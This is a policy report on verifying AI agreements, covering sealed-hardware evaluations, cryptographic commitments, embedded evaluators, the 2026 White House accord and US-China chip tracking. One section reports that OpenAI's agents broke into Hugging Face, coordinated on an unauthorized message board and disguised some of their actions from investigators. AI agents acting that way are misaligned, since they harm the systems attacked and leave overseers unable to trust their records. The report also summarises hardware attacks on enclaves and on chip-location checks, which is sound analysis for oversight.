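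Supporters have sometimes overstated what this trial showed. Harack wrote in April 2026 that the trial's approach could be applied at scale today. But OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, published that summer, acknowledges that the trial used public assets and did not reach its main goal, which was for two organizations to protect their actual secrets. Nobody would have lost anything if the enclave had failed. The trial was also designed to measure how well the organizations could work together, so it provides little evidence of how well the hardware would withstand an attack.

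### The 2026 trial with real secrets

Google DeepMind reached that goal in a trial it announced on 27 August 2026. The trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, inexpensive commercial model whose parameters Google keeps secret. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that audits AI companies, tested the model on questions about dangerous subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. The questions came from a reserve kept by MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains AI tests, and had not been shown to any model before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content.

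*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) gives Google's conclusion that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." The technical report that Trask and colleagues wrote with Google staff shows how much that claim depends on trusting Google.

- Rewriting the software that runs Gemini to use only public components was too much work for the project, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code. It knew this and accepted it.
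- Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system from its public source code and get an identical copy, because building it requires private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and checked the attestation.

An enclave protects its user unless the owner of the computer colludes with the manufacturer of the chip. In this trial Google owned the model, the computer and the service that verified the computer. AVERI had good reasons to trust Google, which had little to gain from stealing test questions and much to lose if caught. A state negotiating with a rival could not rely on such reasons.

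The trial did show that lawyers and security staff at a large company will let a valuable asset into such an arrangement, which some enthusiasts had doubted. It was less informative about the model. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers in its run and gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The model also fitted on a single chip. The largest models need many chips working together, and the pattern and timing of the traffic between those chips could reveal something about the model.

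### Whether enclaves would hold against a major state

Recent research supports Harack's warning against relying on today's enclaves for state secrets. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract signing keys from Intel's protected hardware. With those keys, an attacker could make an unprotected computer pass as a protected one. The 2026 trial used the same family of Intel technology. Chip companies generally say their protection doesn't cover physical attacks. That is acceptable if the computer is in a guarded building whose owner you trust, but under a treaty it might be in a building that belongs to the rival.

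The main makers of chips with secure enclaves, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, are also all American. A Chinese official would have to assume that Washington could press them to cooperate, and an American official would assume the same of Beijing and a Chinese manufacturer. Existing enclaves therefore look adequate for companies protecting commercial secrets from each other, but not for governments that expect the other side to attack the hardware.

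### Commitments and a neutral data center

Harack and colleagues propose an arrangement that would protect secrets even if the rival were a great power. It uses cryptographic commitments, each a short string of characters computed from a piece of data. A party that publishes a commitment can later show the data and prove it hasn't changed, but the commitment doesn't reveal the data.

Suppose a government commits to the number of chips in a data center by publishing a string computed from that number. If it used the number alone, a rival could compute the strings for every number up to a million and look for a match. So the government first combines the chip count with a long random number, which it keeps secret until it opens the commitment.

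In their scheme, the party being checked is the prover and the party checking is the verifier.

1. The prover runs its AI work in its own data center. Hardware that both sides have inspected produces commitments to the code, the data and the models.
2. The verifier receives the commitments, which tell it nothing about the contents.
3. Later, the prover sends the actual data to a neutral data center that both sides have built and guard together. The verifier sends its tests.
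4. Computers there recompute the commitments. If they match the earlier ones, the prover has supplied the true data.
5. The tests run, and only the agreed result leaves the building.

Random sampling would limit how much data the prover has to send. If the verifier chooses which pieces of work to examine only after it has the commitments, the prover can't prepare. If 1 percent of the pieces break the rules, a random sample of 300 will include at least one violation about 95 percent of the time. If only one piece in a million breaks the rules, the chance falls to 0.03 percent. Sampling is therefore much better at catching repeated violations than a single one, although a large forbidden training run would probably leave many pieces of evidence.

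Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the commitments. One relies on the confidential computing features of existing AI chips, so it could start soon, but it inherits their weaknesses. The other puts separate devices on the network cables to record commitments to everything that passes. Because these devices don't need the most advanced chips, two rivals could manufacture them together in an older factory. Joint manufacture matters because nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues think a focused effort might design, build and deploy such devices in as little as several months, but they say many questions about cost and difficulty at scale remain open.

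Using both methods at once would give each side a second check that depends on different hardware. A rival would then have to defeat both and keep their results consistent.

No one has yet built the neutral data center. Harack and colleagues list its design as research still to be done, along with ways to inspect and monitor hardware to prevent tampering. Their estimate that rules about AI work in data centers could become verifiable assumes five years of serious effort. The scheme also puts both sides' most sensitive data in one place, so a successful break-in would do far more damage than an inspector's brief look inside a facility. The prover has to weigh this small chance of a disastrous leak against the steady but limited losses from ordinary inspections.

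Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reach a similar judgment after a literature review and 18 expert interviews. They found plausible solutions to every obstacle they identified, but expect that a determined state could probably evade the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. They also distinguish checking the AI work a state declares from finding the work it doesn't. Commitments help only with declared work. To detect undeclared work, they suggest measuring a data center's power use to see whether the declared work accounts for it, and using whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence to find hidden sites. These methods expose more than a neutral data center does, so a complete system would leak more than the neutral data center alone.

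### How much a checker still learns

Even a perfectly sealed computer can leak secrets through the answers it gives. A yes-or-no answer gives the checker at most one bit of information, but 20 such answers can distinguish about a million possibilities. If a country has hidden something at one of 1,000 sites, a rival can find it with ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes an AI auditor, running inside protected hardware, that would read the secret material and answer up to a fixed number of questions from the checker. The system would log each answer so that neither side could alter it later. The quota limits the leak only if the answers stay short, because a checker who persuaded the auditor to write a paragraph might learn more than hundreds of yes-or-no answers would reveal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates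 that AI systems able to work on sensitive data and release only a harmless result are one to four years away, and warns that a model capable enough for the job may not be trustworthy.

Counting bits also doesn't measure their value. One bit can be the whole secret, as it was for Saddam Hussein if he wanted to keep Iran guessing about whether he had weapons of mass destruction.

Differential privacy is a statistical method that protects individual records by adding random noise to published figures. *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025), from the UK's Government Digital Service, describes a pilot in which an enclave adds up figures from two sites without showing either site the other's numbers. It then adds noise to each total and hides any result below five. At the pilot's noise setting, one person's record can change the probability of any published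 figure by a factor of at most about 2.7. An observer who was 50 percent sure that a particular person was in the data could become at most 73 percent sure after seeing one figure. Each further figure that uses the same person's record weakens the guarantee, and after ten figures the factor could in principle reach about 22,000.

Adding noise to hide individual records works well for medical statistics, where no single patient matters to the result. It suits only some treaty checks. Noise would do little harm when checking a limit on the total number of chips, but if the question is whether a company has trained one forbidden model, noise that hides any single record would also hide the violation.

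Researchers have begun to study how to measure leakage. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) uses language models with planted secrets to distinguish proving that a model leaks from proving that it leaks less than a certain amount. An auditor can prove a leak with one question that draws out the secret, and anyone can confirm it by asking the same question. Proving a limit on leakage is harder because the auditor has to account for every question someone might ask. A red team that finds no leak therefore hasn't proved to the host that leakage is below a given limit.

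Cryptographic proof might close this gap, but it is difficult to apply to AI judgments. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that reads medical records and tells an employer whether somebody is fit for a job. The employer should be able to confirm that the judgment is sound without seeing the records. Earlier mathematical results limit how quickly anyone can check a computation that repeatedly queries an outside source of judgment, even when nothing has to stay secret.

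The trials so far did not measure leakage in this sense. Their published accounts do show what the checker received.

| Trial | Agreed answer | What else the checker received |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cubes, 2016 | Whether two arrangements match | Nothing by design, if the arrangements match and line up |
| GPT-2, 2024 | The results of a small biology test | The model's full architecture |
| Gemini, 2026 | How the model handles dangerous questions | Every response to the questions, which a customer could also have obtained |

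This exposes far less than handing over a model or letting inspectors walk through a laboratory. But the 2024 model was public and the 2026 model was on sale, so the responses were not very sensitive. A government that tested a rival's military AI in the same way would learn a lot about the AI's capabilities, even if the enclave worked perfectly.

### Tests that the checker has to hide

The checker may have secrets too. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain knowledge that would help a person make one. Harack adds that a party that knows the test in advance can prepare for it and pass while defeating its purpose. AI developers can do this without meaning to, because test questions end up in the data they use to train their models. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that, as they read it, found strong signs of this in about half of 31 models.

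In the bubble test, a warhead inspector has to hide only which set of detectors goes behind which object. An AI checker has to hide the whole examination, so the party being examined can't read the tests and can't be sure that they look only for violations. Questions that seem to test safety could also map a rival's most advanced abilities.

Harack and colleagues call this the problem of who watches the watchers. They suggest testing the tests, though they accept that such checks will never be perfect. For example, both sides could run a secret test on models whose properties they already know and see whether it flags the ones it should. Limiting the output to a pass or a fail would also help, since a test that can extract a great deal is less useful for stealing secrets if it releases only one bit.

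A state told only that it had failed a secret test would not know why, and couldn't show that the test was wrong. It might suspect that its rival had invented the failure to justify leaving the agreement. The checker could reduce this risk by publishing a cryptographic commitment to its tests beforehand. After a disputed result, it could then show the tests to a neutral referee and prove that it hadn't changed them. But this would reveal the questions, and the checker would have to write new ones, so a party that disputed every failure could gradually use up the checker's supply.

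## AI companies checking one another's claims

The double-blind trial of Google's model in 2026 depended on sealed hardware. Most checks on AI companies so far have been simpler, with a rival or a nonprofit getting partial access. Companies have also promised much more than they have done. A pledge shows only what a company intends, or wants others to think it intends, so somebody has to check whether the company complies.

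### Two rivals test each other's models

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran internal tests on the other's models to look for misbehavior such as helping users do harm, flattering them or undermining human oversight. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reported Anthropic's results, and OpenAI (2025) published its own the same day.

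Anthropic and OpenAI gave each other little access that a paying customer couldn't get. Each tested the other's released models through the public interface, with some safety filters relaxed so they didn't block the tests. Anthropic's researchers couldn't see the private reasoning that OpenAI's models write before they answer, so they left out the tests that needed it.

Each company found faults in the other's models. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, often helped with clearly harmful requests, such as recipes for improvised bombs. It also reported that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, which it would probably not have done if it only wanted to embarrass its rival. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models protected hidden instructions well, but that some other tricks worked on them more often. The Claude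 models also declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in OpenAI's tests for made-up facts.

Tests can still be unfair by accident. OpenAI's testers wrote one set of prompts by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, and Claude did better than o3 on that set. Claude may have weaknesses that those prompts didn't test.

The exchange wasn't full verification, because neither company was checking whether the other had kept a commitment. It couldn't show how either company trained its models or what either was building next, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results came out. The access was also fragile, and Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew it soon afterward in a dispute over terms of use.

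### Outsiders at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Their joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), describes the terms of their access in unusual detail.

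The researchers worked at OpenAI for six days instead of the planned two. After they pointed out gaps in their evidence, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more data. They ended up with about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on an unauthorized message board.

OpenAI set the scope, which left out earlier incidents during training, its own investigation and its planned remedies. It could also remove any information that wasn't already public, and in return the published report opens with a statement on whether OpenAI removed anything important to the conclusions. The researchers quoted more than 100 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning in their private report. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, let them publish only 30, so they paraphrased others. METR took no payment, though it used free access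 to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

METR also admits it worried that its report might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future. It says this influenced some judgments about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The admission makes the report more credible, but any investigator that depends on companies' invitations has a reason to be gentle with them.

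Even an honest company can hand over false evidence, because its AI agents may disguise some of their actions. Agents did this in about 7 percent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, always on a small scale. The researchers also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

According to The Decoder, METR has since said that for an investigation to be thorough, investigators would have to be able to run the models themselves, see complete records, interview staff and search the training data for earlier incidents. OpenAI voluntarily granted part of this access in August.

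### Evaluators with desks and laptops

An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* had already urged people to prepare for the possibility of slowing AI development, but a call to prepare contains nothing that others can verify. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a debate over whether such preparation made sense, which the Hugging Face attack then made more urgent.

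Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more concrete promise on 12 September, committing the company to give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, whether or not others followed. The evaluators would verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every leading AI company do the same.

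Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right", which did not commit xAI to anything. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what they release.

Anthropic began to carry out its pledge within weeks. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require METR to cut only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of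 model architecture. If METR thinks the cuts are excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what was cut. These terms are considerably better than those METR had at OpenAI in August.

Reviewers who work inside a company can compare what it tells them with what they see. This improves on METR's earlier work with Anthropic. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts and other material, but METR had to assume good faith on many points and said its methods wouldn't withstand a developer trying to game the review.

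Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators, with METR at the top, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but, like METR, can publish freely. Those in the bottom tier, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. The same report described OpenAI's version as still a promise.

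The independence of another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is open to question. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with leading developers. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, or what evaluators should see and report.

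Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel isn't exact. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. There are also fewer embedded evaluators. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks six people can't audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time just keeping up with its documents. Krell sells security services and may have a commercial interest in this criticism, but six people is a small team for the job.

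In November, Amodei confirmed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the evaluators had started work. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praised the companies for letting evaluators in but said they weren't delivering the full access they had promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. Outsiders will be able to judge Anthropic's compliance from what METR publishes and how much Anthropic makes METR cut.

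### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord commits each company to monitoring its models for dangerous abilities and behavior, having an internal team check that the monitoring works, bringing in an external auditor or evaluator, and setting up an independent board committee to receive the reports.

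The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It has no common auditor or testing method, though the companies are to meet regularly to develop standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message as "police yourselves".

Each company picks its own auditor, so a company that wants to get ahead can sign, hire a lenient auditor and truthfully say that it has met the requirement. Signing is therefore weak evidence of restraint, just as agreeing to a harmless inspection is. Failing to sign isn't strong evidence of bad intentions either. Microsoft, Amazon and all the Chinese developers were not among the six signatories, but a Chinese company could hardly have joined an American president's accord, and a firm might prefer to wait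 for a law.

### What a rival can learn

| Arrangement | What the checker sees | Who chooses the checker | What a rival can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 exchange | Released models with some filters relaxed | The two companies, by agreement | Weaknesses in released models, and ideas for tests |
| Hugging Face investigation | Records of the agents' actions and reasoning | OpenAI | The published findings and up to thirty raw excerpts |
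| METR team at Anthropic | Internal tools and risk work, but not customer data | Anthropic | What METR publishes after any cuts |
| White House accord | Whatever the company and its auditor agree | Each company | Whatever either of them publishes |

Unlike the 2025 exchange, in which a competitor did the checking, the other arrangements use a neutral checker, which could carry secrets from one company to another. METR worked inside OpenAI in August and inside Anthropic by October, so it is an obvious route for leaks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture to prevent such leaks, although it says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. METR's embedded team can't show its work even to METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

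Rival companies considering mutual restraint want to know whether both are equally careful. METR could judge this best if the same people looked inside both. With separate teams, it may have to rely on what each team is free to publish.

Outsiders can also steal from a checker. METR disclosed in August that it had two security incidents in 2026, and that in one of them attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. The theft exposed no company's secrets, but an evaluator with inside knowledge of several AI companies would be a more tempting target.

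Some of what rivals learn from checking one another is useful to everyone. Bowman and colleagues wrote that testing OpenAI's models had helped Anthropic improve its own tools, and OpenAI said that Anthropic's tests covered unusual situations that its own tests did not. A follower that copies a leader's tests or safeguards saves money and becomes safer. Leaders are warier of sharing their training methods, which would help a follower build a stronger model but not necessarily a safer one.

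### Whether cautious companies gain most

Amodei thinks caution can spread from one AI company to another. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. Altman's quick promise to match the embedded evaluators fits this account. But Amodei is describing his own strategy, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name whatever practice they think will get them hired.

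The evaluators let Anthropic prove its own conduct, which is half of what a party seeking restraint should gain under the general argument for verification. They don't help it find out what its rivals are doing, which would require the rivals to admit evaluators too and let them publish.

A leading company has a further reason to want verification. Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a follower and cuts its speed by half. If the follower keeps its old speed, the lead disappears in a year. If the follower also saves two months of work by copying what the leader publishes, the lead disappears in eight months. If a verified rule slows both by half, the follower never catches up, and it needs a year to reach the leader's current position.

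A leader that cares only about staying ahead would therefore ask for much the same rule as a leader that fears disaster. Amodei's September essay mentions both concerns. It calls on governments to make other leading companies admit evaluators, and says that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Amodei's June *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already called for mandatory outside testing and, according to The Decoder, for a government agency that could block dangerous models.

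In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, the commentator Saanya Ojha defends Dario Amodei's sincerity by pointing out that he made these arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead and kept making them as Anthropic took the lead. This is fair evidence of conviction, but it isn't conclusive, since a company in second place can also gain from rules that slow the leader most.

Followers complain that rules written for large companies will burden small ones. Lawfare reports that in response, Anthropic points to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, laws on advanced AI whose provisions depend on annual revenue of $500 million or more. Startups reply that the threshold doesn't really spare them. It could also exempt a well-funded laboratory with a powerful model and few customers, the kind of follower a cautious leader should worry about most.

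Verification seems to help a cautious company that is ahead, provided the checks also cover its rivals. A cautious company that is behind gains less, because a rule that slows everyone equally also slows its attempt to catch up. A reckless company loses little under the present voluntary arrangements, because it can choose who checks it and on what terms.

### Competition law

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. An agreement among AI companies to slow down could look like such an agreement, whatever its purpose, and it would disadvantage customers who wanted better models sooner. Amodei says that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

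Embedded evaluators may have come first partly because each company can admit them by its own decision, without promising a rival anything. Testing a rival's released models and publishing the results also seems to carry little risk of collusion, since customers learn as much as the companies do. The risk grows when companies tell each other how much compute they have or when they will release their next model, because a cartel would want the same facts. A neutral checker that reported only whether each company had kept to a limit would hide those facts from rivals, but the companies would still have agreed on the limit.

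The White House accord probably doesn't solve this problem, because a voluntary text that creates no new law is unlikely to exempt anyone from existing law. Legislation could solve it. In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies let AI systems improve their successors. American companies would then be restraining themselves to comply with the law instead of an agreement with one another, and those that had signed nothing would have to comply too.

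## Who would control the checking equipment in a US–China AI agreement

METR's evaluators at Anthropic work on Anthropic-issued laptops in systems that Anthropic runs. The United States and China could hardly accept such an arrangement from each other. Each would want to know who built the equipment monitoring it, who can read the results, and who can turn off the equipment or the computers attached to it.

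In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes a hypothetical deal between the United States and China. Each would have to declare in advance every training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on covered chips, and could carry out such a run only under monitoring. Both could still build what they like, but each would have warning of the other's runs, so neither would have to respond in a hurry to a model it didn't expect.

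*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes tracking chips for a stricter purpose, so that a coalition led by the United States and China could limit the size of training runs and halt dangerous advances. Governments that can't agree on equipment for a warning won't agree on it for a halt, so Daley's weaker bargain is the better place to start.

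Invented numbers can illustrate how precise a chip inventory would need to be. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and an Nvidia H100 chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run at the threshold would keep about 29,000 chips busy for 100 days. In a country with a million such chips, an inventory that missed 3 percent of them could leave enough uncounted for a secret run.

### Who would hold each part

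| Part | Who makes it now | Who could read it | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Chip companies and their customers | Each government, through its own companies | Either government, by telling its companies to stop reporting |
| Functions on the chip | Mainly American designers | The chip's user, and anyone who has its signing keys | The user, or whoever issues licenses if chips need one to run |
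| Sensors on cables and power lines | Nobody on the scale required | Whoever holds the logs | The host, by unplugging them |
| Software | Nobody yet for a treaty | Whoever receives its reports | Whoever can send updates |
| Neutral data center | Nobody yet | Both sides' staff, within agreed limits | Whoever supplies its power |
| Joint secretariat | Nobody yet | Its staff | Either government, by withdrawing |

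Companies under American influence hold most of the chip records. In the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that Nvidia designs about 90 percent of the world's AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of those, and large American cloud companies use about 70 percent. Fist considers this an advantage because few companies would have to cooperate. Beijing would disagree, and Washington would in turn have to trust Huawei's count of its own chips.

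An honest Chinese inventory would also include American chips smuggled in violation of US export laws, and the US government could use it to find the suppliers. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for chips already in China. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of new chips from manufacture to destruction, but they expect chips already in use to be harder to trace.

Functions on the chip offer the closest view of what it is doing. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, explains in the same interview that users of today's chips can often prove a claim about how they used them. Nothing compels an unwilling user to do so. Baker and colleagues describe a stronger version, in which chips slow down unless they regularly receive a signed confirmation that their owner is complying. Whoever signs the confirmations could then cripple a data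 center by withholding them. In a milder variant, a few of the owner's own chips would issue the confirmations while the other side watched the traffic to and from those chips. The other side could then see every confirmation but not block any.

Either version depends on hardware that one side's companies designed. Flaws in the hardware itself usually can't be fixed after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

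Separate sensors avoid some of this, because the parties could choose a simple design and add it to existing machines. A device on a network cable can record what chips send one another, but only if the traffic is unencrypted or the host shares the key, which exposes a great deal of information. A power meter exposes less but provides weaker evidence. A sensor for every chip would mean millions of devices, while one for every rack of servers would be cheaper but less accurate.

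Software is the easiest part of the equipment to change after both sides have approved it. An update that fixes one security flaw could introduce another. If both governments must approve every update, either can delay a repair, but if one government can update the devices alone, it controls what they collect. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping monitoring devices off the internet, partly so that the checking side can't send a command to all of them at once.

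Baker and colleagues propose dividing control by room in the neutral data center, where computers would re-run samples of declared work. The checking side would supply, guard and operate the computers. The side under examination would control everything around them, block wires and radio signals, and search people as they leave. The checkers could then trust the computation, and the host could limit what left the building. But to re-run American work, China might need chips that American law forbids it to buy. Converting the work to run on Chinese chips might be possible. Imitating an American chip in software is practical only for tiny tests, because one expert said it costs about 10,000 times as much.

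Under Daley's plan, national law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare selected records with the chip inventories and request access where they didn't match. Its voting rules would be hard to set. If each government can block requests, a cheating government will block the one that would expose it, but if neither can, a rival can use requests to spy. The secretariat would also have to keep revising the threshold above which training runs must be declared. If training methods became twice as efficient, a run half the size could produce the same model without being declared. Models can also gain abilities after training by reasoning longer.

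Staffing would be difficult too. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that neither country has one agency with clear authority to evaluate the most advanced AI models. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order began a classified process for evaluating cyber risks, but the process is voluntary and several agencies are competing to lead it. In China, at least seven ministries and agencies, plus the army, have a stake.

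### American chips and the question of backdoors

A dispute over smuggling already shows how Beijing might regard American checking equipment. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require that a way to verify the location of advanced chips be in place before they leave the United States. A July draft from the House Rules Committee (2025) accepted audits at the buyer's site, certification by an American company that controls the chips, or a signal between the chip and a trusted server.

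El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) explains that the signal method measures how long a message takes to travel between a chip and reference servers around the world. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there couldn't answer a Singapore server within that time. A smuggler could delay the answer but not speed it up. The method's weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers, because anyone who extracted it could answer from Singapore on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen.

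On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips and said that, according to American experts, Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It offered no evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches and argued that building them in would be a gift to hackers.

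Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so the accusation may have served industrial policy. The worry was still reasonable, because a government that could require a location function by law might later require more. The Senate version of the act already provided for stronger "secondary" protections at a later stage, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry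 Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account.

By then a scandal over links between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese agent had increased support for the bill. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying which chips they have and where. The US Commerce Department would use the location data for audits, and the tool already covered more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Days later the last senator whose consent the bill needed agreed to attach it to the annual defense act, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. In early December 2026 the bill was likely to become law but had not yet done so.

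The act would let Washington locate chips but not disable them. Foster plans a stricter bill for next year that would require each advanced chip to verify an operating license before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). That requirement would come close to the remote shutdown the Chinese regulator had asked about, though Congress would debate it in public.

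These checks enforce a restriction that China never accepted, so they are an example of monitoring that serves a party trying to keep its lead. They would also apply mostly outside China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped sending its licensed H200 chips to China.

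Chinese officials have lately objected more to US chip restrictions than to backdoors. In July Beijing said that adding the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures to the defense bill threatened global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called this "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it ran counter to understandings between the two governments, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told the Communist Party-owned newspaper that domestic pressure and rivalry between departments were driving American policy.

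Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai describe Washington as torn between American companies that want to sell their second-best chips to China and officials who fear that Chinese engineers will use those chips to close the gap. If the researchers are right, American chip policy could change with the balance between these interests, and any change could affect a treaty that relied on American chips.

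MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose keeping export controls out of the two countries' AI talks and limiting the talks to exchanging technical practices. This may be wise for a new dialogue, but it isn't possible in Daley's case, because the records used to verify a training threshold would also help American officials enforce export controls.

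### How better analysis can make agreement harder

Daley argues that improvements in monitoring can make these disputes worse. He describes a loop.

1. The monitored country fears what its rival's AI systems could infer from the data it provides, now or years later, so it provides less.
2. The monitoring country has less to go on and is less sure that its rival is complying.
3. Better analysis restores some of this confidence, but also makes it harder to know what else the analysis reveals.
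4. Domestic opponents of the deal point to the remaining doubt and demand more access, which increases the fear of spying.

Even routine data can be revealing. A series of reports that contain only totals may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures may show how reliable a country's computers would be in a crisis.

The earlier bargaining illustration shows how the loop could end. With moderate leakage, a deal worked when the chance of detection, *p*, was between 0.5 and 0.75. Suppose new analytical tools let the monitor gain more from the same access, raising its payoff from exploiting what it learns from 1.5 + 2*p* to 1.5 + 3*p*. The monitor then keeps the deal only if *p* is at most 0.5. Deterring cheating still requires *p* to be at least 0.5, so a deal works only when *p* is exactly 0.5. If legislators in either capital then insist on 0.6, no deal is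 possible.

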